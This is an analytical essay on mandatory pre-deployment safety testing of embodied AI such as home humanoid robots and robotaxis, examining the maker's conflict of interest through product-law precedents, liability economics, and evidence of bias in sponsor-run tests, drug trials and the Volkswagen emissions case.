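# Mandatory safety testing of embodied AI before deployment, when the developer both tests and profits

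## What is pre-deployment safety testing, and who can carry it out?

Pre-deployment safety testing is completed before a product goes on sale or starts work among people. Much of the law on workplace equipment, cars and medical devices depends on some form of it. Embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, is a newer case. The companies that build these machines now largely test their own products, and they profit when the products pass. Some researchers and policy writers conclude that governments should make testing compulsory.

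### Embodied AI and learned control

One example is NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 for early delivery. The company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a robot that folds laundry, tidies shelves and opens the door to guests. It weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and can lift more than 150 (68 kg). According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports production targets of 10,000 robots in the California factory's first year and more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, which are large for a product with so little history in homes.

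Driverless taxis are much further along. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. That brought the service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Machines of this kind differ from the robots that have worked in factories for decades. A programmed robot arm repeats motions that an engineer specified, so a safety engineer can list what it will do and fence off the space it moves through. No such list exists for a learned control model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of data to turn camera images and instructions into movement. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper, describes one prominent type, the vision-language-action model. It controls a robot much as a chatbot writes text, by predicting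 the next small unit in a sequence, but its sequence mixes images with words.

Ingold (2026) points out in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that robots with such models can follow vague instructions and act in situations their programmers never anticipated. This flexibility also makes them hard to test. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not worked out what will happen next. No line of code contains that mistake, so a tester will find it only by trying tilted tables or something close to them. Software updates add to the difficulty. 1X advertises that NEO gains abilities with every update, so a robot tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

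### What a test involves

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the main parts of a thorough testing programme. Engineers run the control software in simulation, then connect the real hardware to simulated surroundings (hardware-in-the-loop testing). They also break components on purpose to see how the rest of the system copes (fault injection), expose the machine to harsh conditions, and finally try it out in controlled physical trials. These tests check how the machine behaves both when everything works and when something has failed. A robot that completes its chores has passed only part of the test, because its brakes, limits, monitors and fallback controllers must also work together when a fault occurs.

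*Physical AI* also says the record of these tests must contain the hardware and software versions, the model's configuration, the operating limits, the remaining risk, and anything left untested. The last item is awkward for a company to report about its own product. The operating limits matter just as much, because a test result holds only for an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which engineers designed and tested the system. A developer can organise this evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

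### Whether to test, and who tests

Debates about robot testing often conflate whether the law should require testing with who should carry it out. The answers to these two questions can combine in any way, and American product law has an example of each combination.

| | The maker tests | An outside body tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | A humanoid robot for the home | A kitchen appliance for the home that carries an independent laboratory's safety mark |
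| **Compulsory** | A new passenger car, which the maker must certify | A children's toy |

The humanoid belongs in the top left because, as Ingold reports, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the main federal regulator of household goods, has not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. The company largely decides what to test and how rigorously. Toys are in the opposite corner because federal law, summarised in CPSC's *Third Party Testing*, requires a CPSC-accepted laboratory to test every children's product against the safety rules that apply to it. The commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide.

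The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires approval from an independent laboratory for most electrical equipment used at work. But OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) notes that the agency does not regulate import or sale. So a toaster for a staff kitchen would need the laboratory's mark, while the same toaster in a private kitchen may carry the mark even though OSHA does not require it there.

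US law requires car manufacturers to certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, according to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020). The test procedures in those standards apply to NHTSA's own compliance tests. Strictly speaking, then, manufacturers must certify their vehicles and have good grounds for doing so, but the law does not require them to run those tests.

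Whether a product must meet a safety standard is a separate question from who may confirm that it does, as one trade dispute shows. In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept a supplier's own declaration for electrical products in place of a laboratory's approval, and in 2010 OSHA declined. Both sides agreed that the products had to meet a safety standard, but they disagreed about whether the supplier's declaration was enough to show it.

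The table's two columns can overlap, because testing a product and certifying it are separate acts. OSHA allows its recognised laboratories to accept test results from other parties they have vetted, which can include the manufacturer, so an outside body's certificate can rest partly on the maker's own tests. For toys, by contrast, the laboratory does the testing and the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate if the toy passes, under the rules in CPSC's *Testing Certification*.

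### Four legal arrangements

Self-certification means that the maker declares that its product meets the legal standard, and no one else approves the product before sale. American cars are certified this way, and NHTSA issues no approvals, labels or certificates for them. OSHA calls this first-party attestation because it comes from the supplier. A second-party attestation comes from the user of the product.

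Third-party testing is done by a body separate from both the maker and the buyer, though that body may not be independent. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals that would let the developers of the most advanced AI models choose their own safety auditors, because an auditor who depends on the developer for business also has a conflict of interest. The article is about AI models in general, not robots, but the same concern applies to any laboratory that a robot maker selects and pays.

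Premarket approval is stricter about timing because the maker may not sell the product until an authority has agreed. For vehicles, this is usually called type approval. In the European Union, the assessment before sale is often done by a notified body, which is an organisation, frequently private, that a member state has designated for the task. The maker may still run the tests itself, since an authority can reach its decision by reviewing the maker's own data.

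Post-market surveillance consists of inspections, incident reports and recalls once a product is on sale. It matters most where makers certify their own products, because the regulator first checks the product independently after people have started using it. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, and NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) lists duties to report defects, notify owners and provide a remedy. A regulator without such powers is in a poor position to rely on makers' declarations. OSHA reached that view about itself after an earlier proposal in 2005, because it believed it lacked the authority and resources for measures such as recalls, bans and confiscation.

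### The argument for compulsory testing

Advocates rarely set their case out step by step. A reasonable reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Embodied AI systems can injure people.
2. The company that tests such a system gains when the system passes.
3. Testers who gain from a pass understate risk.
4. Other industries with this problem answered it with compulsory testing.
5. Embodied AI is like those industries in the relevant ways.

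Conclusion: the law should require safety testing of embodied AI before deployment.

The premises do not quite support the conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 are objections to who does the testing, while the conclusion is about whether testing should be compulsory. A law that required robot makers to test their own robots would not remove the bias. The argument also assumes that compulsory testing in those other industries worked well enough to justify its cost. Its advocates seldom state this assumption, and the fact that those industries adopted testing rules does not prove it.

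Hardly anyone disputes that embodied AI, such as a car or a machine that lifts 150 pounds, can injure people. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. They also cite research in which attackers bypassed the safety limits of commercially available robots, which could let them use a robot to harm people deliberately. We still don't know how often injuries happen or how severe they are, and that determines how much testing is worth paying for. The best evidence will come from crash and injury records that also include the miles driven or hours worked.

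A maker that tests its own product gains from a pass almost by definition. 1X calls NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth", and its announcement supports the safety claim by describing a soft body and gentle movements, with no test results. Still, wrongly passing a product can be expensive for the maker. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that lawsuits and the threat of regulation give companies reasons to make products safe, although firms will under-invest where buyers cannot judge the risk, and failures can also harm people who never bought the product. Evidence on liability and insurance bears on whether the maker does gain from a pass, because it shows how much a careless maker stands to lose.

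Premise 3 is that such testers understate risk, and an incentive to do so does not establish that they do. OSHA requires its laboratories to be independent to prevent "self-dealing" by firms that certify their own products. This requirement shows that a regulator took the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is. Measuring it requires comparing the results of sellers and outsiders who tested the same kind of product, or studying cases in which someone changed how testers were chosen and paid. Such evidence exists for other industries but is much harder to find for robots.

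The fourth premise is historical, and the histories of workplace equipment, cars and medical devices provide mixed evidence for it. American car safety law is a precedent for compulsory certification, but also for letting manufacturers do the certifying themselves. Anyone who cites it in support of outside testers has to explain why it supports their case.

Most of the serious disagreement is about the fifth premise, that embodied AI resembles the older industries. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the objection with car crashes. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physical causes of the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good score on one set of tasks gives no firm guarantee about the next task. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) records a panel discussion at a congress of automotive engineers,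 where the panel also named proving safety in unpredictable surroundings among the biggest obstacles to deployment.

The objection is strong, but it applies to only part of a robot. Tests of how hard an arm can strike, how quickly the brakes stop it and whether the machine topples over measure ordinary physics, and should generalise much as crash tests do. The objection does apply to tests of the control model, such as whether it swings the arm while a child is standing there. The comparison with crash tests is weaker still for robots that change after sale. According to Ingold, the CPSC concedes in its own reporting that traditional premarket testing is insufficient for products that learn from their owners. MLex (2026) found similar concern at an AI summit in Singapore, where there was pressure for continuous testing and monitoring rather than one-time certification alone. The most important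 evidence here is from studies of how well robot tests predict behaviour in new surroundings.

### The proposal of Perlo and colleagues

Perlo and colleagues make one of the fullest cases for mandatory testing. A later version of their paper, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. They want national bodies to require embodied AI systems to pass safety evaluations and be certified before public use. Each system would come with a "model card" describing its training, its performance on safety benchmarks, where it is meant to operate and what precautions the manufacturer has taken. Lawmakers could then restrict the system to the settings it is meant for, and audits of manufacturers could enforce the scheme.

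Besides moving parts, the evaluations could cover resistance to hacking and to prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, the durability of the hardware, and the "reality gap", the tendency of models trained in simulation to behave differently in the physical world. Requirements would rise with the risk, so an AI toy would face a different test from an autonomous limousine. Perlo and colleagues leave technical experts to define the categories. Ingold, who also calls for assessment before sale, proposes four tiers, from stationary assistants such as smart speakers up to humanoids that care for children, the elderly or the sick. A home robot with arms and hands, such as NEO, would fall into the third. For updates, Ingold adopts a US Food and Drug Administration practice in which the maker obtains approval in advance for defined categories of software change.

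Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments could either set up a national testing laboratory within their existing AI safety institutes or give the job to private bodies, but they do not favour either option. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, predicts that third-party certification will emerge but does not argue that outsiders test better. Leaving the choice open is defensible in a first proposal, but it means that Perlo and colleagues' scheme, as it stands, would make testing compulsory and only partly resolve the conflict of interest. The model card would presumably draw heavily on the manufacturer's own information, and how far it could be trusted would depend on the audits.

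Perlo and colleagues consider whether the market might produce safe robots without compulsory testing. They suggest that a reputation for safety could sell robots, much as Apple has marketed privacy. They doubt this will be enough, because competitors may race to market and companies will have a financial incentive to resist oversight. Their reply is plausible but brief, and they offer no supporting measurements from robotics. Their argument about practical obstacles is stronger. Existing consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locking mechanisms, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate embodied AI. Few reliable benchmarks exist for anyone else to use either. A government that made testing compulsory now would still have to decide what counts as a pass and find someone competent to judge it.

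## Why might a market leave products under-tested?

A company has a commercial reason to test its product when the test saves or earns it more than the test costs. Society benefits from the test when the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. If these conditions always coincided, companies would already run every worthwhile test, and a law requiring testing would be redundant. Economic theory gives several reasons why they can differ, but these show only that a market can leave products under-tested. Estimating the size of the gap in a particular industry requires evidence from that industry.

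### Harm to people outside the sale

A robot's maker and buyer agree on its price. If the robot knocks over a passer-by, that person suffers harm that neither the maker nor the buyer had to consider, which economists call an externality. Better-informed buyers would not help much, because someone who knew exactly how often a cheap delivery robot hit strangers could still decide to buy it. Perlo and colleagues list package delivery and security patrols in public spaces among the current uses of embodied AI. In both, most people near the robot had no part in buying it.

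The usual remedy is liability, which makes the passer-by's injury a cost to the maker. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares the two main rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to take the socially best amount of care. Let *x* be the injurer's spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best amount of care minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays *h* after every accident, so its own expected cost is the same total. Under negligence, an injurer that takes the best amount of care pays no damages, and taking that amount is its cheapest option.

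These results assume that victims sue. A victim has no reason to sue over an injury that costs less than the lawsuit, and Shavell notes that this holds even when a precaution costing a hundredth as much as the injury would have prevented it. The negligence rule also requires courts to know how much care was enough. Shavell says courts would find it hard to include research and development in that standard, and testing a new kind of machine is similar to research.

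### Buyers who cannot tell safe from unsafe

When a product endangers only its buyer, a buyer who knows the risks will pay less for it, so the maker loses money by neglecting safety even without a lawsuit. But buyers often don't know the risks.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose buyers would pay $20,000 for a safe robot and $12,000 for an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. If they think half the robots on sale are safe, they will offer $16,000. A maker that spends $17,000 to build and test a safe robot loses money at that price and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only unsafe robots remain, they offer $12,000. Nobody sells safe robots any more, although buyers would have paid $3,000 more for one than it cost to build and test. CLS Blue Sky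 Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) describes the general result, which is that the market fails when no seller discloses quality.

Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" assumes that sellers know whether their cars are defective, but the maker of an untested robot may not know whether it is safe and would have to pay to find out. If buyers won't believe a good result, the maker has little reason to pay for one, and neither side learns how safe the robot is.

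### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Liability also deters less when the injurer's assets are smaller than the damage it can cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 of assets who faces liability of $100,000 and so treats the accident as a loss of only $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on the plant's safety, and may build the plant when it should not be built at all.

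Even a large company can therefore be judgment-proof. For a robot maker, this depends on the worst accident its products could cause, and one fault in a control model shared by thousands of robots could injure many people.

Insurance may not fill the gap, because the same lack of assets gives a firm less reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

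### A worked example

Suppose a robot maker is considering $10 million of testing. Without the tests, there is a 15% chance of an accident that causes $200 million of harm. If engineers run the tests and fix the faults they find, the chance falls to 5%. Testing therefore avoids $20 million of expected harm (10% of $200 million), for a net gain to society of $10 million.

The firm's calculation starts from the same $20 million. Half the time, no successful claim follows an accident, perhaps because the victims cannot prove that the robot was at fault, which leaves $10 million. When victims do win, the firm has only $150 million in assets, so it cannot pay a quarter of the $200 million bill. This reduces its expected saving from testing to $7.5 million. Testing would cost $10 million, so the firm does not test.

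The calculation follows a formula in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Society counts the full harm *h*. The firm counts *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a successful suit and *y* is the firm's assets. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Firm's saving from testing | Does it test? | Society's net gain from testing |
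|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $7.5m | No | $10m |
| Tests cost $7m | $7.5m | Yes | $13m |
| Claims succeed 80% of the time | $12m | Yes | $10m |
| Firm has $200m of assets | $10m | Breaks even | $10m |
| Courts double the damages | $7.5m | No | $10m |
| The accident would cause $2bn of harm | $7.5m | No | $190m |
| Tests cost $25m | $7.5m | No | A loss of $5m |

When injurers escape half of all claims, the textbook response is to double the damages so that the expected payment equals the full harm. Doubling has no effect here because the firm already loses everything it has when it loses in court. For the same reason, a tenfold increase in the harm does not change the firm's decision. In the last row, the firm is right not to test, and a law requiring the test would waste $5 million. The economic argument therefore supports compulsory tests only when they are worth their cost.

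The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the firm might test after all. Without testing, it expects to pay 15% × ½ × $150 million, or $11.25 million. If courts treat the tests as sufficient care, a firm that runs them expects to pay nothing, even for accidents that testing fails to prevent. This is why Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less pronounced under negligence. But a court would have to know which tests a careful maker would have run, which is hard while reliable benchmarks are scarce.

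Buyers could also change the firm's decision by paying more for tested robots. The firm needs only another $2.5 million, or $250 a robot if it sells 10,000, which is little next to the $20,000 price of a robot like NEO. Whether buyers would pay it depends on who gets hurt. Of the $20 million of harm that testing avoids, $12.5 million would otherwise go uncompensated. If a fifth of that uncompensated harm falls on buyers, and they understand the risk and trust the tests, they should be willing to pay the extra $250, but they have no selfish reason to pay anything if it all falls on bystanders.

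### Races to sell first

A firm that bears the full cost of the harm its products cause may still skip testing if a rival could reach the market sooner. Suppose two firms each pay for all the harm their products cause, so that testing brings each a net gain of $10 million but delays its launch by six months. Firms that launch together earn $50 million each from sales, while a firm that launches six months ahead earns $70 million and leaves its rival $30 million.

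If both firms test, each makes $60 million. If only one skips the tests, it launches early and makes $70 million, while the other makes $40 million. If both skip, each makes $50 million. A firm therefore makes $10 million more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip. A law that required both to test would raise each firm's earnings from $50 million to $60 million, so some companies might welcome one.

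The result depends on how much the head start is worth. If launching first shifted only $5 million of profit from one firm to the other, both would test voluntarily. The example also leaves out customers, who would wait longer for a useful product if the firms tested. Perlo and colleagues raise the possibility of a race among robot makers but do not estimate what a head start in robotics is worth, so this is the least certain of the four failures.

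### Liability or safety regulation

Compulsory testing is a form of safety regulation, and governments could rely on liability instead. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

Either liability or regulation can have the advantage, depending on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves safety decisions to the firm, which helps when the firm understands its product better than a regulator does. Regulation has the advantage when the regulator knows more, as it might if it collected accident reports from a whole industry. In Shavell's 1983 model, a regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk, so low-risk firms spend too much on safety and high-risk firms too little. This loss is smaller when the firms are similar, which is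 an argument for sorting robots into risk tiers before deciding how to test them.

An injurer's inability to pay for the harm it causes is a reason to regulate, because a firm has to meet a testing requirement before it sells anything, whatever its assets. The chance that an injurer will escape suit is another reason. Shavell thinks it matters most for health and environmental risks, where the harm may be hard to trace or spread thinly over many people.

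Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers cost money only after someone has been hurt, while a regulator also has to check products that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage is limited, because lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

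Shavell judged that societies had, broadly, divided the work between liability and regulation sensibly. He also argued that using both is generally better than choosing one. When firms remain liable, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the riskiest firms will go beyond it to avoid paying damages. Under a testing rule alone, a firm that passes every required test pays nothing for the harm its product still causes, and may therefore sell too much of it. But if firms have very few assets or hardly ever face a successful claim, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

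*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the best outcome for society. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close when tests were cheap, even if developers could pay only limited damages. A revised version (2026) considers taxing developers for the harm they are likely to cause, but the tax falls short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The revised paper prefers a two-stage policy in which the regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to release or needs a restricted trial, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. This policy reaches the best outcome in the paper's model, but it demands more than a testing requirement does, because someone must have the power to refuse release.

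Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, defend safety standards for a different reason, which is that courts make mistakes. Even careful firms therefore face the risk of unpredictable lawsuits, which may keep useful products off the market. If society gains more from innovation than the innovator does, it may be worth finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting standards on that basis. On this view, a testing law could encourage companies to enter a new industry.

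### Would reputation be enough?

However, a company with a dangerous product may lose customers. In the worked example, a threat to $2.5 million of future profit would make the firm test, and an established brand may have far more than that at stake.

Reputation works best when customers buy often and notice failures quickly. Serious accidents are rare, so a good record is weak evidence that a firm was careful. Suppose a buyer initially thinks the firm in the example is equally likely to have tested or not. The firm has a 95% chance of avoiding an accident if it tested and an 85% chance if it didn't. After seeing no accident, the buyer should raise the probability that the firm tested from 50% to only about 53%. An accident should lower it to 25%, but by then someone has been hurt. A new company has no record to judge, and one close to bankruptcy has little future business to protect.

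### What silence reveals

A more ambitious reply is that buyers can judge quality without waiting for accidents. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers of good products will reveal their quality, so buyers can infer that sellers who stay silent probably have worse products.

Suppose robots come in five equally common types, with expected harm to the buyer of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. Each maker knows its own figure and can prove it. If none of them publish, buyers assume the average, $300, so the $100 and $200 makers gain by publishing. Buyers then expect $400 from the rest, so the $300 maker publishes too. The average of the remaining two is $450, so the $400 maker publishes as well. Only the $500 maker stays silent, and buyers can infer its figure. If markets worked like this, no one would need to make sellers disclose anything.

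*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that the chain of disclosure breaks when some firms have not tested. Suppose half the makers of each type don't know which type they sell. Buyers cannot tell a maker that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result. By the same reasoning as before, they will expect about $343 of harm from a silent maker, so a maker that knows its figure is $400 or $500 gains by saying nothing. Buyers then underestimate the harm from these makers' robots and overestimate the harm from untested ones, which averages $300.

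This seems close to the position of someone buying a home robot today. When a company calls its robot safe without publishing test results, as 1X did in its announcement of NEO, the buyer cannot tell what the company has found. The company could hire an auditor to confirm that it holds no unfavourable results, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that this would fail because private auditors, unlike a government, cannot compel testimony or issue subpoenas. The argument also assumes that buyers can believe the results a company publishes, which is doubtful if sellers' own tests are biased.

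### When compulsory disclosure discourages testing

The main result of Polinsky and Shavell's paper is that requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products can discourage testing, because a company that doesn't look for bad news has none to report. This can undermine the purpose of disclosure, which is to stop companies from protecting bad products by staying silent.

For example, a firm might face no liability and have a product that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. Its profit would be $64 million if buyers knew the product was low-risk, $16 million if they knew it was high-risk, and $36 million if they expected average risk. These figures fit the version of Polinsky and Shavell's model in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

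With compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests will earn either $64 million or $16 million, an average of $40 million. A firm that does not test earns $36 million. Testing is worth the $4 million difference to the firm, so it will not pay $5 million for a test. The information is worth $8 million to society by Polinsky and Shavell's measure, because more people buy the product if it is low-risk and fewer if it is not. In this version of the model, the private value of testing is always half the social value, since the firm cannot capture all of what its customers gain.

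Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all such firms test. Buyers distrust silence, so a silent firm earns about $28 million. A firm that tests earns $64 million after a good result and the same $28 million after a bad one, since it can hide the bad one. Testing is now worth nearly $18 million to the firm, so it will readily pay $5 million for it. But half the time the firm will hide the result from customers because it is bad.

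Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to acquire it, so either rule can be better. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when one effect outweighs the other. In their basic model, the two rules lead to the same outcome under strict liability, because buyers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk.

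Compulsory testing avoids the dilemma because the firm can no longer choose ignorance. In the example, a law that required both the $5 million test and publication of the result would give society information worth $8 million. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose what they find. Enforcement should also be easier, since the regulator knows that a result exists and only has to ask for it. Universal testing would also make Grossman and Milgrom's argument hold again, because buyers could no longer mistake a silent firm for one that had never tested. Publication would still do little for bystanders, because buyers can ignore a risk to other people. Protecting bystanders requires either liability or a rule that keeps products that fail the test off the market.

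Regulators know too little to require every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds (68 kg), but not for anyone heavier, and did not have to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. Companies can still have a reason to skip tests that aren't required. For example, a bicycle maker that suspects its cables wear out too soon has a reason not to check if it would have to report the finding.

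## Does it matter that the seller runs the tests?

Even when the law requires a company to test its product and publish the result, the company usually chooses the room, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure. These choices can let an unsafe product pass without anyone reporting a false result. Premise 3 of the argument for compulsory testing is that companies with something to gain understate risk. The evidence on this comes mostly from drug trials and from car and aircraft certification, and more recently from outside reviews of AI developers.

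### How a bad robot can pass

Suppose a household robot drops or hits something in 5% of trials. To pass its safety test, it must complete 50 trials without a failure. If a tester runs the test once, in rooms chosen at random, the robot has about an 8% chance of passing (0.95⁵⁰).

If the maker may run the whole test ten times and report the best run, the robot is caught only if every run contains at least one failure. The chance of that is 0.923¹⁰, or about 45%, so about 55% of the time the robot passes and the maker can truthfully report 50 trials with no failures.

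Other choices have a similar effect. For the row on tidy rooms, suppose half of people's rooms are tidy and half are cluttered, and the robot fails 1% of the time in tidy rooms and 9% in cluttered ones, for an average of 5%.

| What the maker does | Chance that the robot passes |
|---|---|
| Runs the test once and counts every trial | 8% |
| Runs it ten times and reports the best run | 55% |
| Runs it once and strikes out up to two failures as mistakes by the test crew | 54% |
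| Runs it once, in tidy rooms only | 61% |
| Keeps going until it has 50 clean trials in a row | Certain in the end, after 240 trials on average |

Discarding two failures helps the maker about as much as nine extra runs, and it is harder to object to because some failures really will be due to loose cables or test crew mistakes. But an engineer who needs a pass will look for a loose cable after a failure and probably not after a success. Rerunning a test after repairing a fault is also legitimate, but on paper a lucky second run looks the same as a successful repair.

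These practices make a pass less informative. Suppose a buyer thinks a robot's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After a single honest run with no failures, the buyer should be about 89% confident that the rate is 1%. If the seller reports the best of ten runs and it has no failures, the buyer should be only 64% confident, because a robot with a 1% rate would almost always have at least one run without failures, and a robot with a 5% rate would do so more than half the time. A buyer who doesn't know how many runs there were can't tell which figure to use.

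Most of this can be fixed while the maker still runs the tests. Before the first trial, the maker, or preferably a regulator, sets the rooms, the number of trials and the grounds for discarding a trial. The maker then reports every run. Ten complete runs of this robot would show about 25 failures in 500 trials, which would not mislead anyone. Using an outside laboratory without these rules would help less, because a laboratory can also rerun a test, and has some reason to if it depends on the maker for business.

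### Testing to persuade an approver

A firm can also mislead an approver even if it publishes all its results. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research to win approval for a product. At first, neither the firm nor the approver knows whether the product is good. Both see the results as they gradually arrive and revise the probability that it is. The firm earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the approver gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

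In the simplest arrangement, the firm makes one request, which the approver must accept or refuse. The firm then stops testing as soon as the evidence is just strong enough to win approval, because further tests could only cost it money or undo its case. If the results get bad enough, it gives up.

For example, suppose an approver loses three times as much from a bad robot as it gains from a good one. It will approve once the probability of a good robot reaches 75%, where the expected gain and loss are equal. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 designs are good and that research costs nothing. On average, the approver will approve 80 designs, including all 60 good ones and 20 of the 40 bad ones. Its loss from the 20 bad designs cancels its gain from the 60 good ones, so it ends up no better off than if it had refused everything. The firms capture the whole benefit of the research without hiding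 any results.

The approver can do better if it has the power to ask for more evidence. But because it doesn't pay for the research, it will demand a lot, and firms facing a higher standard give up sooner, including some with good products. Both sides do better still if the approver announces its standard in advance. Henry and Ottaviani find that it should then set a lower standard than it would when deciding case by case, to keep firms from abandoning their research too early.

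They relate these arrangements to the history of American drug law. At the start of the twentieth century, companies could largely decide when to sell a drug. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required safety data before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later gained the power to demand more. After thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments in 1962 led to the present system, in which the FDA can set its standard before research begins.

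If research were free and delay harmless, a standard announced by the approver would prevent every mistake. When research is expensive or delay does harm, the announced standard largely loses its advantage, and society can do better if the firm controls the process. The approver's standard doesn't account for the firm's costs or potential earnings, so firms abandon too many good products. This matters for robots because physical trials are slow and use up expensive machines.

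The model leaves out liability and recalls, so its firm loses nothing when a bad product is approved. It also assumes that results are public, though Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the firm kept them private until it applied, provided the approver could see how long the research had lasted. A maker that reports only its best run out of ten hides how long its research lasted. An earlier draft, Henry and Ottaviani (2014), also covers firms that withhold results.

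### Sponsored trials in medicine

Many medical researchers have compared studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others, so medicine has data that robotics lacks. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug or device studies by source of funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, pooled from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, pooled from 29 papers).

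Sponsored studies did not look worse on the standard checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, how they followed patients up, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the bias.

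Even a flawlessly run trial can address a question chosen to favor the sponsor, just as a robot maker can run a flawless test but only in tidy rooms. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions among the ways sponsors can influence a study, along with its design, conduct and analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. There is some direct evidence of spin, since conclusions matched results about a sixth less often in sponsored studies than in others.

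Sponsored trials may also produce favourable results without any distortion, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random and companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect to win. That would not explain why the conclusions go beyond the results. The senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence "definitive", but in the review Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

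The figure on harms is the most relevant to safety testing, but it is also the weakest. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. Their pooled ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be large in either direction. The review therefore gives good reason to expect that makers overstate how well their products work, but almost no evidence on whether they understate the dangers. The result also doesn't isolate first-party testing, because sponsored studies include those that a company paid for and outsiders carried out.

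### Volkswagen, Daihatsu and Boeing

Certification scandals provide more direct evidence about safety and environmental tests. They show how first-party testing fails but not how often, since people chose to investigate these companies because something had gone wrong.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software relied on signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

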